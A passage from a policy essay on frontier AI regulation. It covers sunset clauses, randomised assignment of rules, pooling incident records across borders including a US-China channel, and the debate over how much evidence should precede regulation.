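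Sunset and review clauses require legislators to return to a rule on a fixed date, which makes it more likely that someone will use the results of a comparison. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has considered temporary rules of this kind. ACUS's *Regulatory Experimentation* (2017) quotes the law professor Zachary Gubler, who counts a rule as an experiment only if the agency designs it from the outset to produce information for a more permanent decision, so an expiry date alone isn't enough. ACUS's *Learning from Regulatory Experience* (2017) adds that agencies need to know how well alternative rules would work, as well as how serious the problem is.

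AI rules usually leave open what information should lead to a change. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, found that four prominent frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and China's Interim Measures, all allow for revision without specifying what evidence it would require. For example, it's unclear what the EU would have to learn before adding a type of system to its list of high-risk uses. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules can't anticipate every development. But legislators who set no conditions can keep or drop a rule for any reason. They could at least commit to a few conditions, such as requiring more frequent audits if auditors miss more than 30% of planted defects.

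It also matters whether a safety law or a company's permission to operate expires. If a safety law lapses after ten years without a catastrophe, legislators may conclude that nobody needed it, although ten clean years prove very little. Where a failure would be irreversible, it's safer to let the permission expire, so that the company has to show again that it can operate a dangerous system safely. That puts more of the burden on companies, and a slow regulator could stop a useful product by failing to reach a decision.

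### Assigning rules by lot

Assigning rules at random is the strongest way to ensure that observers can trace failures to the rule. In *Randomizing Law*, Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin (2011) propose that governments assign people, companies or jurisdictions to different legal rules by lot, as medical researchers assign patients to different drugs. In a large enough trial, the groups will be similar in every other respect, including those that nobody thought to measure.

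They trace the idea to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who in 1935 described a test for a woman who claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. He proposed giving her eight cups in random order, four of each kind. Someone just guessing would have a 1 in 70 chance of sorting them all correctly.

The same arithmetic limits what regulators could learn from randomising whole frontier companies. Six developers can be divided between two rules, three under each, in only 20 ways. Even if all three under rule B did better than all three under rule A, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20. With four developers, two under each rule, it would happen one time in six. Regulators could learn much more by randomising smaller things, such as whether each audit is broad or narrow, or which reporting form a company uses for each incident.

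Abramowicz and colleagues also propose self-executing experiments, in which the law changes automatically according to the result. A legislature might decide that broad audits will become compulsory if they find at least 20 percentage points more planted defects than narrow ones. Legislators who expect opposite results can both vote for this, since each side expects the result to favor it. They would have to specify whether the estimated gap or the low end of its plausible range must reach 20 points, because in the audit example the gap was 30 points but the range began at 12.

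Governments have little experience with randomised trials of rules. Abramowicz and colleagues report that since 1968 most randomised policy experiments have tested social services or criminal justice, and that almost none have varied the legal duties of ordinary citizens or companies. The difficulties they list include cost, ethics, unequal treatment and spillovers between groups. The ethical objection is especially serious for frontier AI, because no regulator should randomly choose which developers go without protection against a catastrophe, so a trial would have to compare rules above a common minimum. Random assignment would not make catastrophes more frequent, so an observer would still need about 68 of them to tell rules A and B apart by outcomes alone.

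### Sharing incidents across borders

Comparing rules by their failures requires enough failures to count. Regulators can partly meet this requirement by pooling their records of near-misses. To do so, they need a shared definition of an incident and a common measure of usage, such as the number of hours that agents ran. They also need a way to recognise duplicates, since the Hugging Face attack, for example, might appear in the records of California, the European Union and New York.

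Someone then has to pick out the reports that matter. Morone and Woodhouse write that a problem like the one that began the Three Mile Island accident had occurred at the Davis-Besse plant several years earlier. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received a report but apparently overlooked it among thousands of others.

Pooling works best when the systems are alike. American companies bought only a few basic types of reactor, but Morone and Woodhouse found that differences between makers, generations and sites still made it hard to apply the lessons of one plant to another. They thought a single standard design would be ideal for learning, and that France came close to having one. But a flaw in a standard design affects every plant at once. Frontier AI is already somewhat uniform, because a few models serve most of the world.

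The most ambitious attempt at sharing so far is a channel for AI incidents between the United States and China. The United States announced it after Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Axios reported. The channel could be valuable, since Chinese developers work under different rules and an accident in either country could harm the other. But urgent warnings alone wouldn't give the two governments a common record for comparing their rules. They would also have to exchange reports of routine near-misses and figures for how much companies use their models, and each would worry about revealing weaknesses to a rival. If they shared only the incidents they couldn't hide, the comparison would mostly reflect how much each could keep secret.

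### How much evidence should come first?

All these arrangements impose burdens before anyone knows how large the danger is, and researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should have before adopting them. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that policy should both draw on scientific evidence and help produce it. They want policymakers to look for ways to produce evidence faster when experts disagree about a risk. In a 2024 article, many of the same researchers asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy".

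Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent governments from ever getting that evidence. Companies decide what to disclose, and lawyers commonly advise them not to write down dangers that might come up in court. Harms that are hard to measure or have never happened before get less attention than familiar ones. Industries have also used calls for more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, who had led research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

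Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what companies may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because duties such as registering models, reporting incidents and allowing outside assessment produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such goals and judge that, as of February 2025, the United States had fully met only one, by setting up a national AI institute. The state frontier AI laws have since added others, including incident reporting.

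A break-even calculation supports demanding much stronger evidence for a ban than for a reporting duty. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a reporting duty that costs $10 million a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of that catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. A ban that costs $100 billion a year would have to lower it by 10 percentage points. The case for the duty still depends on it costing as little as its supporters claim and leading to action when it reveals a danger.

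The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. As Casper and colleagues acknowledge, the 2024 article also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, although it didn't specify what regulators should do about them. Their criticism is more personal when they turn to conflicts of interest. They point out that five of the article's seventeen authors had business ties that it didn't disclose, and that it later added only a general note. Readers should know about those ties, but the ties don't show that the article's argument is wrong.

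The California report, whose lead writers included Rishi Bommasani, counts historical comparisons, simulations and scientific reasoning as evidence, along with observed harm. It notes that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. It recommends transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but takes no position on any particular bill. It also supports states trying new policies while keeping their rules similar enough to limit the burden on developers. These aims conflict in practice, because a state can learn little from a neighbour with the same law.

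More evidence won't necessarily help the regulator if companies supply most of it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the public comments that American agencies receive, describes a risk of "information capture", in which companies gain influence over a regulator through the volume and complexity of what they submit. Requiring companies to produce 1,000 pages of safety documents could have the same effect on an office with ten staff. Planted faults are useful here too, because the regulator knows the right answers before the documents arrive.

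A government can also run out of time while it collects evidence. Kolt and colleagues compare AI to a pandemic, in which a lockdown does the most good early, when officials know least, and may achieve little once the infection has spread. The case for strong action can therefore weaken as the evidence improves. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that governments have tended to manage risks better when they understood how the harm would occur, even if the technology was new. That is encouraging for managing AI-assisted cyberattacks, which work in familiar ways, but much less so for preventing a loss of control over a highly capable model, because experts disagree about how it would happen.

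Historical examples of delay, such as tobacco, come mostly from cases in which the warnings were right. Recombinant DNA research is an exception. The feared epidemic never came, and the early rules proved stricter than necessary. Scientists put up with some inconvenience for a few years, and the National Institutes of Health relaxed the rules as results came in. A government that restricts frontier AI early can hope for a similar outcome only if it pays for tests that could prove it wrong and is willing to loosen the rules if it is wrong.
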